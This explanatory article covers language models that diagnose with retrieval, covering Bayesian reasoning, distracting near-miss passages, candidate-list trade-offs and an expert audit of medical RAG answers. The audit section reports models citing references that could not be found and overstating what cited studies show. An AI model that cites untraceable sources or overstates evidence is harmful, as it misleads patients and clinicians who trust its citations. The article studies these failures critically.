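# Retrieval-augmented diagnosis by language models: when retrieved candidates mislead and when to ask before answering

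## How a language model makes a diagnosis, and where retrieval enters

A large language model is a program trained on a large body of text to predict how a text continues. Given a description of symptoms and a request for a diagnosis, it writes a likely continuation, one word or fragment of a word at a time. It draws on what it learned in training, which is stored in its parameters, the billions of numbers that make up the model. Retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) adds a search before the answer. A search program looks through a collection for material related to the request and puts it in the prompt, the text that the model processes before it starts to write. In diagnosis, that material may be a page of a guideline, the records of earlier patients, or a list of diseases to choose from. It sometimes corrects the model's diagnosis and sometimes leads it toward the wrong disease. For some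 patients, no search of the medical literature would be enough, because nobody has yet asked them for information needed for the diagnosis.

### The differential and how a finding changes it

An invented patient, a woman of 45, tells a chatbot that she is tired all the time and that her joints hurt. A clinician would start from a differential diagnosis, or differential, which is a ranked list of the conditions that could explain a patient's findings. Hers is long. *Polyarticular Joint Pain in Adults* (Foster, Day and Miller, 2023), a review for family doctors, lists osteoarthritis and rheumatoid arthritis among the most common chronic causes of pain in many joints. It also lists lupus, psoriatic arthritis, gout, Lyme disease, parvovirus, viral hepatitis and HIV. Her tiredness hardly shortens the list. Thousands of diseases share a limited number of symptoms, according to the National Academies'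 *Improving Diagnosis in Health Care* (2015), which gives fatigue as its example of a symptom that fits too many of them.

The list of possible diagnoses shrinks as facts come in. The National Academies describe diagnosis as a loop in which clinicians gather information, interpret it, revise the working diagnosis and ask whether they have enough information to stop. They need to reduce uncertainty only enough to make the next decision about care.

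Each revision has an exact form. Write the chance of rheumatoid arthritis as odds, meaning the probability that she has it divided by the probability that she does not. Then:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The prior odds are the odds of disease before the finding, and the posterior odds are the odds after it. The likelihood ratio is how often the finding occurs in people with the disease, divided by how often it occurs in people without it. Suppose her doctor puts the probability of rheumatoid arthritis at 10 percent, or odds of 1 to 9. A blood test for antibodies against cyclic citrullinated peptide (anti-CCP) comes back positive, a result roughly 12 times as common in people with the disease as in people without it. The odds become 12 to 9, a probability of about 57 percent. A negative result has a likelihood ratio of about 0.36 and would have lowered the probability to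 about 4 percent.

The same positive result means much less in someone who was unlikely to have the disease before the test. It raises a prior probability of 1 percent to only about 11 percent. Even a good test therefore produces many false positives in general practice, where most people with sore joints have something else. In a 2026 evaluation of the test in that setting, *Primary care anti-cyclic citrullinated protein antibody testing for rheumatoid arthritis*, 54 percent of positive results were correct, a share known as the positive predictive value.

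A doctor can multiply the odds of a disease by the likelihood ratio of each new finding, provided each finding adds separate evidence. Swollen joints and morning stiffness both come from inflammation, so treating them as independent counts much of the same evidence twice.

For a whole differential, the calculation multiplies each candidate's probability by the likelihood of the finding under that candidate, then rescales the results so they add up to one. A disease missing from the list starts with a probability of zero, and no finding can raise it. The rescaling divides its share among the listed diseases, so a wrong candidate can appear well supported.

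A language model can answer without running this calculation. Its text may rank diseases or give them percentages without any explicit table of priors behind it. Bayes' rule (the name for the formula above) is still a fair standard for judging the answer. The differential should shift with each finding about as much as the finding's likelihood ratio warrants, and it should not shift just because a retrieved page resembles the case.

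### Why look anything up

Kim, Sohn and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Medicine*, give two main reasons to add retrieval to a language model already trained on a large amount of medical text. First, medical knowledge changes after training ends, as guideline bodies revise their advice and regulators approve new drugs. Second, clinicians need sources they can check, and a model working from its parameters alone can cite references that do not exist. A doctor can open a retrieved passage and see whether it supports the advice.

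Rare diseases are another reason to use retrieval, and perhaps the best one for diagnosis. A model may learn little about a disease that appears in only a handful of papers, but one good description in the prompt could be enough for the model to recognise it. Kim and colleagues expect retrieval to help most when it supplies information the model lacks, cannot reliably recall or tends to confuse with something else. Hospital protocols and a patient's own records also fit this description, since a model will normally have seen neither in training.

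### From the patient's message to an answer with citations

Before a retrieval system is used, its builders collect documents, clean them and cut the text into chunks, often about a paragraph long. In *A Systematic Study of Retrieval Pipeline Design for Retrieval-Augmented Medical Question Answering*, Sultana, Moosa and colleagues (2026) keep each chunk inside one section of a textbook and never end it mid-sentence, so that a description of one disease does not run into the next. An embedding model then turns each chunk into a vector, a long list of numbers, so that texts with related meanings get vectors pointing in similar directions. The stored vectors form the index.

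The choice of collection limits what a system can retrieve. Felde, Buchkremer and colleagues (2026), in *Low-energy small language models with retrieval-augmented generation can surpass large-model performance*, indexed rheumatology guidelines from European, American and Scottish bodies. These suit the woman with sore joints if she has a rheumatic disease, but would probably help her little if she has hepatitis. Kim and colleagues used a broader collection that combines 23.9 million PubMed articles with textbooks, clinical guidelines and Wikipedia. It is far more likely to contain something relevant to her, but it also contains far more irrelevant material.

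Her message becomes the query. The same kind of embedding model turns it into a vector, and the search ranks the chunks by cosine similarity, a measure of how closely two vectors point the same way. Many systems also run a keyword search, which gives more weight to exact matches on uncommon words such as the name of an antibody, and merge the two rankings. Both methods measure how much a passage resembles the query, not whether it would help tell lupus from rheumatoid arthritis in this woman.

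Patients describe their symptoms in different language from textbooks, so some pipelines have a model rewrite the query before retrieval. Sultana and colleagues prompt the model to use 8 to 12 words of formal terminology and to remove narrative details "that do not appear in textbooks". This makes sense for finding textbook pages, but it also removes some details specific to the patient. Their system keeps the original question as a query alongside the rewritten one.

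The next step is reranking. The vector search is fast because it compares vectors computed separately for the query and for each chunk. A reranker scores the query and one chunk together, which is usually more accurate but slower, so it works only on a shortlist. In Sultana and colleagues' pipeline, the search returns up to 150 passages and the reranker's top six go into the prompt. Felde and colleagues retrieve three passages and rerank those same three, so their reranker can change the order but cannot add a passage that the search ranked fourth.

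The search finally passes on k items, called the top-k. Kim and colleagues set k to 16 in their main configuration. A small k may leave out the one passage that mattered, while a large k lets in more distractors, which are passages or candidates that resemble the material for the right answer but don't support it.

The program then pastes the top-k passages into the prompt with the patient's message and, usually, an instruction to cite sources. The model generates the citations in its answer the same way it generates every other word. The basic design does not guarantee that a sentence follows from the passage cited beside it. A grounding failure occurs when an answer appears to rest on retrieved evidence but cites irrelevant evidence, omits relevant evidence or misreads the evidence.

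### Passages, past cases and candidate lists

The pipeline works in much the same way whatever the collection contains, but different contents do different jobs in a diagnosis.

Explanatory passages come from textbooks, guidelines and papers. They mostly inform the likelihood ratio, for example by stating how often lupus causes joint pain or what else raises a given antibody. For the 45-year-old woman, a good passage would explain how the pattern of affected joints differs between rheumatoid and psoriatic arthritis.

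Similar past cases are records of earlier patients with their final diagnoses. If eight of the ten most similar records ended in rheumatoid arthritis, 80 percent is a reasonable prior only if the archive resembles the population the patient comes from. A rheumatology clinic's archive contains people whom other doctors had already referred, and published case reports tend to describe unusual cases.

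A candidate list consists of the diseases or syndromes supplied to the model as possible answers. In general medicine, a syndrome is a recognised cluster of findings; in traditional Chinese medicine, it is a pattern label that the practitioner assigns from symptoms, tongue and pulse. The survey *Medical Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2026) describes DiagnoseGPT, a system that uses a disease retriever to recall candidate diagnoses. A candidate list constrains the answer more directly than any other retrieved material. An instruction to choose from a list that omits hepatitis rules out that diagnosis, while a retrieved passage about lupus does not.

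### What can be looked up and what has to be asked

A better search could find missing medical knowledge, meaning what is true of diseases and of patients in general, but facts about this patient have to come from her, an examination, a test or an existing record. The review by Foster and colleagues contains a good deal of medical knowledge relevant to her case, but nearly every piece of it can be applied only with a fact that she has not given.

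| What a search can find | What it leaves open about her | Where the answer is |
|---|---|---|
| Symptoms that have lasted six weeks or more count as chronic, which changes the differential | When the pain began | The patient |
| Morning stiffness of an hour or more suggests inflammation | How long her joints stay stiff | The patient |
| Swollen, warm joints suggest an inflamed joint lining | Whether hers are swollen or warm | An examination |
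| Ticks in some regions carry Lyme disease | Where she has been | The patient |
| Some medicines can cause drug-induced syndromes | What she takes | The patient or her record |
| Anti-CCP antibodies favour rheumatoid arthritis | Whether she has them | A blood test |

Lyme disease shows the problem most clearly. Foster and colleagues advise testing for it only when the patient has a history of exposure or other consistent signs, such as a bull's-eye rash. A search that ranks this passage first has succeeded by any measure of relevance, but the model still cannot tell whether to recommend the test, because the patient has not said whether she has been exposed to ticks or had a rash. Fifty more passages on Lyme disease would not change that. Records of fifty similar patients could show how often people like her had been exposed to ticks, but not whether she had.

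Retrieval can supply facts about a patient when it searches the patient's own file. *Leveraging Large Language Models for Accurate Retrieval of Patient Information*, a 2025 study, applies the method to medical reports. Such a file might include her prescriptions and last year's blood results, but it will not include this morning's stiffness.

A model that lacks such a fact can still write a fluent answer, but the answer may rely on an assumption in its place. Felde and colleagues report treatment recommendations based on the model's false assumption that the patient had already received certain treatments. The model can instead ask for the missing fact, and medical knowledge also helps it choose what to ask. The survey *Medical Reasoning with Large Language Models* describes MedRAG, a system that looks for gaps in a knowledge graph (a map of linked medical facts) that would separate the candidate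 diagnoses if filled, and turns them into follow-up questions. Another system, MEDIQ, decides at each turn whether to request more evidence or give its diagnosis.

A model commits when it gives a diagnosis now, and defers when it passes the case to a clinician without one. Committing without enough information to support the diagnosis is called premature closure, an error doctors also make. Asking a question has drawbacks too, since it takes time and patience at least, so whether it is worth asking depends on how likely the answer is to change what happens next.

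### Measuring the steps separately

A single score for the final answer leaves out much of what happens across these steps. Precision@k is the share of the top-k passages that are relevant. If two of the top five passages are relevant to the woman's case, precision is 40 percent. This figure depends on how "relevant" is defined. Kim and colleagues count a passage only if it supports at least one fact that an adequate answer must contain, so a passage can be on the right topic and still not count.

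The basic measure for candidate lists is candidate coverage, the share of cases in which the list includes the true condition. If the list includes the true condition for 80 out of 100 patients, a model that must choose from it can correctly diagnose at most 80 of them, however well it reasons.

For diagnosis, Recall@k is the share of cases in which the true condition is among the model's first k diagnoses. Kim and colleagues call this Hit@k. Recall@1 counts only the top answer. Recall@5 is more lenient and suits a tool meant to remind a doctor of possibilities. If Recall@5 is high but Recall@1 is low, the model often lists the right disease but ranks another above it.

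The figures for final answers don't show how the model reached those answers. Suppose the woman does have rheumatoid arthritis, the search returns five passages about worn knees, and the model answers "rheumatoid arthritis" with a citation to one of them. The answer counts as correct, even though the retrieval failed and the cited passage doesn't support the diagnosis. A doctor who trusts the system because it cites sources would be misled about why it was right.

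*RAG-X* (Sivakumar, Sugumaran and Qiang, 2026) sorts responses by whether the retrieved text contained the answer and whether the response adhered to that text. It calls a response effective use when both are true, and information blindness when the text contained the answer but the model failed to use it. A response is a correct rejection when the text lacked the answer and the response did not rely on it. The woman's case falls into the remaining category, lucky guess. That label is a little unfair, since a model may have learned in training that her symptoms fit rheumatoid arthritis. But its training won't help with a guideline issued last month, and a test made up of familiar diseases won't reveal that the search is broken.

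## Why near-miss documents mislead, and what retrieving more of them does

Suppose that the 45-year-old woman with tiredness and sore joints has rheumatoid arthritis. If the search returns a page about kidney stones, the model will probably make little use of it. A page about psoriatic arthritis is more dangerous because it describes swollen joints, stiffness and fatigue, so the model can write a sensible-looking answer from it. Different conditions often share surface features like these, and *Ruling Out to Rule In* (2026) points out that search models built for medicine do not explicitly deal with the problem. A large k lets these near misses into the prompt as distractors.

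### Measuring how distracting a passage is

Amiraz, Cuconasu and colleagues (2025), in *The Distracting Effect*, put a number on this. They gave a model a question and a single passage that did not contain the answer. The prompt told the model to answer from the passage, or to output "NO-RESPONSE" if the answer was not there. Abstaining was therefore always the right thing to do, and the score is the probability that the model did something else:

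distracting effect = 1 − P(model abstains, given the question and the passage)

When given a passage that scores 0.9, the model answers nine times in ten. A weakness of the score is that a model may ignore the instruction and answer from what it learned in training. Amiraz and colleagues therefore use it mainly to compare passages for the same question, reasoning that this problem should affect all of them about equally.

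The study used 4,700 general-knowledge questions, not medical ones, from four public collections, and took its passages from Wikipedia. A separate model removed any passage that stated or implied the right answer. Among the remaining irrelevant passages, those near the top of the search ranking were the most distracting on average, and the average effect decreased down the ranking. The irrelevant passages that a reranker placed in the top five were more distracting than those that the search alone placed there. This held across models from 3 to 70 billion parameters, and mostly the same passages distracted all of them.

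Amiraz and colleagues explain the pattern as a kind of filtering. An irrelevant passage ranks near the top only if something about it misleads the search, and the same feature can mislead the model. A reranker filters more strictly, so it removes the material on kidney stones and perhaps on worn knees, but keeps the page on psoriatic arthritis.

So a better search can make each remaining error more likely to mislead the model, though it need not do more harm in total. Suppose a weak search returns the wrong passage for 40 of 100 patients, and the passage misleads the model in 30 percent of those cases, or 12 patients. A better search returns the wrong passage for only 20 patients but misleads the model in half of those cases, or 10 patients. It also finds the right passage for 20 more patients.

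A distractor can lower accuracy even when the correct passage is also in the prompt. Amiraz and colleagues paired the correct passage with one whose distraction score was either below 0.2 or above 0.8. The low-scoring passages lowered most models' accuracy by a few points at most, while the high-scoring ones lowered it by 6 to 11 points. Size gave only partial protection, as the largest model, Llama 3.3 70B, still fell from 81 to 75 percent. Training helped more. After the researchers trained an 8-billion-parameter model on highly distracting examples, its accuracy on one collection's questions with no relevant passage in the prompt rose from 13 to 32 percent. Training on ordinary search results raised it only to 21 percent.

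### Near misses and random documents

The idea that some irrelevant documents do more harm than others goes back at least to Cuconasu, Filice and colleagues (2024), in *The Power of Noise*. They gave four small models the document containing the answer, then added either near misses (high-ranking search results without the answer) or random Wikipedia documents. Llama 2 answered 56 percent of questions correctly with only the correct document. Its accuracy fell to 43 percent when one near miss was placed before that document, and to 49 percent when one random document was placed there instead.

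When Cuconasu and colleagues added 14 near misses to the correct document, Llama 2 scored 41 percent. With 14 random documents instead, it scored 59 percent, slightly better than with the correct document alone. This gain appeared when the correct document was right next to the question. When they moved it to the far end of the prompt, 14 random documents cut accuracy to 35 percent. Another model, Falcon, never gained from random documents added to the correct one. But near misses did more harm than random documents for every model, position and number of documents in the experiment.

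*A Single Pass Captures the Gain of Document Assessment in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Lee, Eo and colleagues, 2026) later isolated this difference with a newer model, Mistral 7B. For each of 500 trivia questions, it mixed up to five useful passages with five useless ones. The model scored 71 percent when the useless passages came from other questions, but 42 percent when they argued for a plausible wrong answer. Having the model first rate every passage for relevance and keeping the five best added six or seven points in both conditions, so the gap stayed about the same. The misleading passages were deliberately false, so the test probably overstates the danger for medicine. A retrieved page on psoriatic arthritis may be entirely accurate but about a different disease from the patient's.

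### Distractions inside the case description

Irrelevant text can also come from the patient. *Medical large language models are easily distracted* (Vishwanath, Alyakin and colleagues, 2025) introduces a test called MedDistractQA, which adds one irrelevant sentence to questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam. Some sentences used a medical term as a joke or figure of speech, and others gave a medical detail about somebody else. In one question, a drowsy man with slurred speech smells of alcohol, and his aunt mentions a friend who carries candy for low blood sugar. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, diagnosed low blood sugar and cited the candy as part of its reasoning.

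Accuracy fell by 1 to 18 points, depending on the model. Proprietary models lost about 4 points on average and general open models about 11. Telling the models to ignore irrelevant information made no significant difference.

Vishwanath and colleagues also tested retrieval, adding the best-matching paragraph from a standard textbook, *Harrison's Principles of Internal Medicine*, to the original questions, which did not contain the pointless sentences. The change in accuracy ranged from a loss of 10.3 points to a gain of 1.9. This is good evidence that a textbook paragraph can itself be a distraction. They state that retrieval did not solve the problem of pointless sentences either, but they did not test whether the paragraph would help a model that the aunt's remark had already misled. It might not, because a search that uses the whole case as its query would include the remark and might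 return pages about low blood sugar.

The weakness persists, at least in open models of moderate size. In *EXCISE*, Hong, Son and colleagues (2026) wrote sentences that each suggested a particular wrong option and kept the ones that worked best on a reference model. With these sentences added, nine open models lost 19 to 32 points. In one example, a model reasoning step by step labeled a remark about a parrot a red herring, then used it as a clue.

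Hong and colleagues had more success by intervening inside the model. Attention is the mechanism through which a model draws on earlier words, and when they blocked it for the added sentence, average accuracy across four models rose from 41 to 64 percent, close to the level without the sentence. In a real case nobody marks the pointless sentence, so their method has to find it. It picks the sentence with the most influence on the answer and blocks it only if the model's internal representation shows that it fits poorly with the rest of the case. This recovered 17 to 23 points of accuracy in three models and lowered accuracy by about 2 points on questions that had no distraction. It would probably help less against a retrieved near miss. Unlike the sentence about the parrot, the page on psoriatic arthritis fits the case well, which is why the search returned it.

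### Coverage, selection and the choice of k

Because a larger k adds distractors along with relevant passages, *Dynamic Context Selection for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) argues against using one fixed k for every query. For a candidate list the trade-off has a simple form. When the model must choose from the list, coverage caps its accuracy, and the rest depends on how well it chooses:

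accuracy = C × S

C is candidate coverage, and S is the chance that the model chooses correctly when the true condition is among the candidates. C cannot fall as k rises, because the top 20 candidates include the top 5. But S usually falls, because the model has more wrong answers to choose from.

In a hypothetical group of 200 patients, with k at 5, the list includes the true condition for 120 (C = 0.60), and the model picks it for 70 percent of those. That makes 84 correct diagnoses, or 42 percent of all patients. With k at 20, the list includes the true condition for 150 patients (C = 0.75), but the model picks it for only half of those. That makes 75 correct diagnoses, or 37.5 percent.

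The averages understate the harm. Thirty patients have the true condition on the longer list but not on the shorter one. If the model gets 12 of these right, it must be getting only 63 of the original 120 right, down from 84. The longer list would then add 12 correct diagnoses but cost the model 21 that it previously got right.

If S at k = 20 were 0.60 instead of 0.50, the longer list would give 90 correct diagnoses, or 45 percent, which is more than the shorter list gives. The two lists break even when S at k = 20 is 0.56, which is 0.42 divided by 0.75. In general, a larger k gives more correct diagnoses when coverage grows by a larger factor than selection shrinks. In the original example, coverage grew by a factor of 1.25 and selection shrank by a factor of 1.4.

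*CLEAR* (Guo, Yan and colleagues, 2026) provides medical evidence about S. It kept the right answer among the options and increased the number of plausible wrong ones from one to three, and accuracy fell with each addition. For Qwen 2.5 72B, a large open model, the second wrong option lowered accuracy on licensing-exam questions by about 7 points and the third by another 4. On difficult real cases from the *Journal of the American Medical Association* (JAMA), the drops were about 10 and 7 points. Part of this decline is due to chance, since the accuracy of random guessing would fall from 50 percent to 33 and then to 25. The weakest models' losses look much like that. The 72-billion-parameter model's losses on exam questions were about half as large, so it resisted the extra options to some extent. These questions also had at most four options, far fewer than a list of 20 diseases or syndromes.

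The formula needs another term if the model may answer from outside the list:

accuracy = C × S + (1 − C) × R

R is the chance that the model gives the true condition when the list omits it. S now covers every correct answer given when the true condition is on the list, whether the model took it from the list or remembered it. With R at 0.20 for both lists, accuracy in the original example becomes 50 percent for the short list and 42.5 percent for the long one. The short list gains more because it omits the true condition more often, so the model has more chances to answer correctly from its own knowledge. R may change as k grows, because every item on a list without the true condition is a distractor.

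A model may choose a wrong answer even when it is allowed to reject every option. Guo and colleagues also replaced the right answer with "None of the above". On the JAMA cases, which still had three wrong options, GPT-5.2, the strongest model available when they ran the tests, chose "None of the above" only about half the time and otherwise picked a wrong option. When the replacement was "I don't know", it chose that in 25 percent of cases.

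### More documents in medical tests

For passages, C becomes the share of cases in which the search finds the right material, and S also depends on whether the model reads that material correctly. *Iterative Multimodal Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Medical Question Answering* (2026) gives a rough idea of how often each part fails. One rater sorted the system's errors on licensing-exam questions by their main cause. In 36 percent of the errors, the search had no relevant page in its top 100, and in another 20 percent, a filter dropped a relevant page. In 30 percent, the model had the right page but reasoned from it incorrectly. Passing more pages to the model could prevent some errors in the first two groups, but not those in the third.

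In *When Retrieval Doesn't Help*, Nourbakhsh, Slavin and colleagues (2026) varied the number of retrieved documents (k) from 1 to 50, using abstracts from PubMed, an index of biomedical papers. They tested five open models with 7 to 72 billion parameters. For questions with free-text answers, going from 5 documents to 50 changed scores by less than 0.2 points on a 100-point scale. The scale measures how many words an answer shares, in order, with a reference answer, so an answer that named the wrong disease in otherwise similar sentences would lose very little.

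The multiple-choice results are more informative, and they differ by model. Llama 3.1 8B did best with 5 documents. Mistral 7B's score fell steadily after 3 documents, to 51 percent at 25. But Qwen 2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 70B did best with 25 or more. Size alone does not explain the difference, because Qwen 2.5 7B is also a small model.

Nourbakhsh and colleagues also tested what happens when the search succeeds. They chose 100 research questions with the answers yes, no or maybe, for which a judging model had found enough information in the results of all four of their search methods. With keyword search, Llama 3.1 70B improved from 41 percent without documents to 66 percent with them. Qwen 2.5 72B fell from 38 to 35 percent, even though the evidence was in its prompt. When they mixed in 20 unrelated documents, the Llama model fell from 66 to 26 percent, below the 41 percent it scored without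 documents.

This is hard to reconcile with *The Power of Noise*, where random documents were harmless. Position may explain part of the difference, because the benefit there depended on having the correct document next to the question. The models and questions also differed. It would still be unwise to assume that unrelated pages won't harm a model's answers.

Retrieval worked much better on rare cases. In *When Cases Get Rare*, Lee, Zhang and colleagues (2026) wrote 639 questions from published case reports, asking for the diagnosis, test or treatment that came next in situations the usual guidelines did not cover. They altered details such as the patient's age and added unrelated illnesses, and physicians checked the results. Without retrieval, GPT-5.2 answered 56 percent correctly and MedGemma, a medical model from Google, 37 percent. The models then received one, three or five case reports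 retrieved from a collection of 53,617.

Lee and colleagues also measured how often the search found the report behind each question, and how well each model did when given that report alone (90 percent for GPT-5.2 and 79 percent for MedGemma). With these measurements, the formula with its extra term gives the accuracy to expect if additional reports did no harm. Here S is the score with the right report alone, and R is the score with no retrieval. The table compares the expected accuracy with the actual accuracy, both in percent, using the best search model.

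| Reports supplied | Right report among them | GPT-5.2, expected | GPT-5.2, actual | MedGemma, expected | MedGemma, actual |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 64 | 78 | 77 | 64 | 63 |
| 3 | 78 | 82 | 81 | 70 | 64 |
| 5 | 83 | 84 | 82 | 72 | 60 |

With one report, the expected and actual figures nearly agree for both models, so a single wrong report seems to have left them about as accurate, on average, as no report. This calculation assumes that questions whose reports are easy to find are no easier to answer than the rest, which may not be true. As k grew, GPT-5.2 lost a point or two to the additional reports but gained more than that from better coverage. MedGemma lost about 12 points with five reports, more than it gained from better coverage. The five reports fit easily in its prompt, so missing text did not cause the loss.

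A larger k is therefore not always harmful. With the same search and questions, five reports were better than one for GPT-5.2 and worse than one for MedGemma. The size of the benefit depends heavily on the collection, though, and this one contained the report from which Lee and colleagues had written each question. If a doctor's patient is so unusual that nobody has published a similar case, C is zero at every k, and supplying more reports only adds near misses.

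## An expert audit of medical retrieval, passage by passage

Kim and colleagues had 18 medical experts check a retrieval system by hand, passage by passage and statement by statement, because a score for final answers does not show where the system went wrong. GPT-4o and the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B, both released in 2024, each answered 200 queries once with retrieval and once without. The experts made 80,502 judgments on the resulting 800 answers.

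### Must-have statements and the three stages

Half of the queries were exam-style cases from MedBullets, a collection for doctors preparing for the US licensing exam. The other half were questions from *K-QA* (Manes, Ronn and colleagues, 2024), which patients had asked doctors on an online health service. Physicians wrote a reference answer to each K-QA question. Other physicians then split each answer into single facts and marked each one "must have" or "nice to have".

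A must-have statement is one that an answer must include to be medically adequate. For example, the reference answer to a question about whether ringworm itches contained three must-haves and a fourth statement about ringworm that had nothing to do with itching. Some must-haves contain a choice. For a patient with diabetes and high blood pressure, one recommends either an ACE inhibitor or an ARB (two types of blood pressure drug), but not both.

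The exam cases came with written explanations but no list of must-have statements, so Kim and colleagues had GPT-4o extract statements from the explanations and pick out the must-haves. The 200 queries had about 1,900 must-have statements in total. K-QA contains only 892, so GPT-4o chose more than half of the statements that the experts used to judge its own answers. It may have favored facts that it tends to mention, which would raise its scores relative to Llama's. This bias should have less effect on the comparison between answers with and without retrieval.

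The experts scored three stages:

- **Retrieval.** They compared each of the top 16 passages with each must-have statement for that query. A passage was relevant if it fully or partly supported at least one of them.
- **Selection.** They traced the references in each answer back to the retrieved passages and checked whether those passages had counted as relevant.
- **Answer.** They judged each statement in the answer true or false, which gives its factuality. They also checked how many of the must-have statements it included, which gives its completeness.

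The experts did not know whether an answer came from a system with or without retrieval.

### What the search found and what the models cited

Only about 22 percent of the top 16 passages were relevant, or three to four per query. For 31 percent of queries, the search found no relevant passage at all. About 15 percent of passages were relevant for the exam cases, compared with 28 percent for the patients' questions from K-QA. Kim and colleagues attribute this difference to the dense detail of history and symptoms in the exam cases. That is a bad sign for diagnosis, because a description of a real patient looks more like an exam case than like a K-QA question, which averages ten words.

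Together, the 16 passages supported only about 33 percent of the must-have statements (40 percent for the patients' questions and 26 percent for the exam cases). For the rest, the model had to rely on its training. The scores do not show how many of the irrelevant passages were distractors, because the experts used the label "no support" both for passages on unrelated subjects and for passages that contradicted the right answer.

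GPT-4o cited about half of the relevant passages it received, and Llama little more than a quarter. An average GPT-4o answer cited 1.8 relevant passages and 2.6 irrelevant ones, so about 41 percent of its citations to retrieved passages were relevant. For Llama the figure was 43 percent. Choosing passages at random would have given about 22 percent, so the models had only a limited ability to pick out useful evidence.

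These figures probably make the citations look worse than they were. The experts compared each cited passage with the must-have statements, not with the sentence that cited it, so a citation that supported a correct but minor point could still count as irrelevant.

The models also added references of their own, which the prompt allowed. These made up 10 percent of GPT-4o's references and 38 percent of Llama's. Kim and colleagues searched online and could not find 13 percent of these added references for GPT-4o and 77 percent for Llama. On average, Llama gave more than one untraceable reference per answer, even with 16 real passages in its prompt.

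### One question about ibuprofen

A patient asked for the safest amount of Advil, a brand of ibuprofen, to take at one time. The search returned several studies that used 400 mg as the standard single dose for adults. Some were bioequivalence studies, which test whether two products deliver the same amount of a drug to the body, and others evaluated safety. The passages covered the right drug and single doses, but using 400 mg as the standard dose in a study does not show that it is safer than 200 mg.

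GPT-4o then produced an answer in which 400 mg, the figure the studies had in common, was the safest dose. Kim and colleagues judged this an overstatement and think the repeated mention of 400 mg in the passages probably caused it.

At the audit's retrieval stage, a passage about volunteers taking 400 mg could support a must-have statement about the usual dose, but not one about the safest dose. At the selection stage, an expert could trace the reference to a real passage that mentions 400 mg. A patient who looked for the number in the cited study would also find it. The mistake is in the step from "usual" to "safest", which only the factuality check tests directly.

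A similar error occurred with a blood test. Without retrieval, GPT-4o classified a level of 28 ng/mL of the hormone prolactin as normal. With retrieval, it classified the same level as abnormal, apparently because a passage gave an upper limit of 25 ng/mL, which did not fit the context of the question. Using the wrong reference range could wrongly add a disease to a patient's differential diagnosis.

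Some failures were much cruder. When a patient asked whether poison ivy is contagious, the search returned text about the DC Comics character Poison Ivy and a 1992 film of the same name, and Llama's answer described the character.

### Errors and omissions in the answers

With retrieval, the share of answers without a factual error fell from 68.0 to 62.0 percent for GPT-4o and from 39.5 to 38.5 percent for Llama. This measure is strict because one false statement fails an entire answer, and the average answer contained about 20 statements. The share of individual statements that were factual fell by less than two percentage points for both models.

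The comparison is controlled because the same model answered the same queries under both conditions. The exact size of the drop is uncertain, though. Six points is only 12 answers out of 200, and the study compared one answer per query in each condition, from models set to vary their wording. The experts also agreed only moderately on whether a statement was true (0.51, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance). The evidence that ordinary retrieval failed to help is stronger. On the full set of exam questions from which the cases came, GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 71.1 to 70.5 percent with retrieval, and Llama's from 49.4 to 45.8.

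The cause of the errors is harder to determine. Llama's statements were true 94 percent of the time when they cited a relevant passage and 86 percent when they cited an irrelevant one. For GPT-4o, the figures were 97 and 95 percent. Irrelevant passages may well have misled Llama, as the experiments on distractors would suggest, but this comparison shows only an association. The two groups contain different statements, often from different queries, and a query for which the search finds little may be harder to answer anyway.

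Retrieval also affected what the models left out. The table shows the percentage of must-have statements that each model's answers conveyed with and without retrieval. The rows group the statements by what happened to their supporting evidence.

| Evidence for the statement | GPT-4o without retrieval | GPT-4o with retrieval | Llama without retrieval | Llama with retrieval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retrieved and cited | 68.2 | 71.7 | 50.5 | 56.9 |
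| Retrieved but not cited | 65.3 | 60.6 | 57.2 | 56.0 |
| Not retrieved | 64.2 | 62.1 | 51.3 | 44.8 |

The last row, which covers statements for which the search found no evidence, is the most informative. Llama conveyed about 51 of every 100 such statements without retrieval but only 45 with it, even though it could still draw on its training. GPT-4o conveyed about two fewer per 100 with retrieval. These are net losses, so each model may have dropped more statements than this while adding some it had missed without retrieval.

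For the 45-year-old woman with tiredness and sore joints, this could shorten her differential. A model answering from its training might mention hepatitis. Given 16 passages about rheumatoid and psoriatic arthritis, it might write about only those two diseases, although its training hasn't changed and no passage suggested that hepatitis was unlikely.

The comparison within the last row is fair because the search had found or missed the evidence before the model wrote anything. The other two rows depend on what the model cited. A model that includes a fact is more likely to cite a passage for it, so the gain in the first row partly results from how the statements were sorted. It does not prove that getting a model to cite more passages would make its answers more complete.

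Even the last row does not explain why the facts disappeared. The prompt explicitly allowed the models to use sources outside the passages, so they had not been told to ignore their own knowledge. Kim and colleagues suggest distraction as an explanation for a related loss, in the row for evidence that the search found but the model did not cite. The much longer prompt could also have had some effect by itself. To separate these explanations, researchers would have to vary the content of the passages while keeping their length the same.

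### Repairing the search and filtering the evidence

Kim and colleagues tried to fix the system with two changes, without retraining either the search model or the model that writes the answer. The first is query reformulation, in which the model answers the question without retrieval and that answer becomes the search query. The woman writes only that she is tired and her joints hurt, but a first answer might mention rheumatoid arthritis and anti-CCP antibodies, which are much better terms for searching medical papers. The second is an evidence filter, a version of Llama 3.1 8B that they trained on the experts' relevance judgments for 3,200 passages. It reads each passage with the query and discards the passage if it finds no supporting evidence.

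In tests on queries left out of its training, the filter discarded about a third of the relevant passages, and 59 percent of those it kept were relevant. GPT-4o, used as a filter without special training, discarded two-thirds of the relevant passages, but 70 percent of those it kept were relevant.

Reformulation raised the share of relevant passages from 13 to 32 percent on one set of exam questions, although the filter, not the experts, rated relevance here. In diagnosis, it also risks reinforcing a wrong first guess. If the model first guesses psoriatic arthritis but the woman has rheumatoid arthritis, the new query will favor pages on psoriatic arthritis, and the filter may keep them because they support the guess and fit her symptoms.

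On average, the repair still helped the weaker model, Llama 3.1 8B. In a test with 32 passages on five sets of multiple-choice medical questions, it averaged about 54 percent without retrieval, 56 percent with ordinary retrieval and 61 percent with both changes. Neither change gave consistent gains alone. GPT-4o gained up to 3.4 and 6.6 points on the two hardest sets, and nothing on the other three, where it already scored between 86 and 93 percent without retrieval. Its gains are the best from several choices of k, so they are somewhat inflated.

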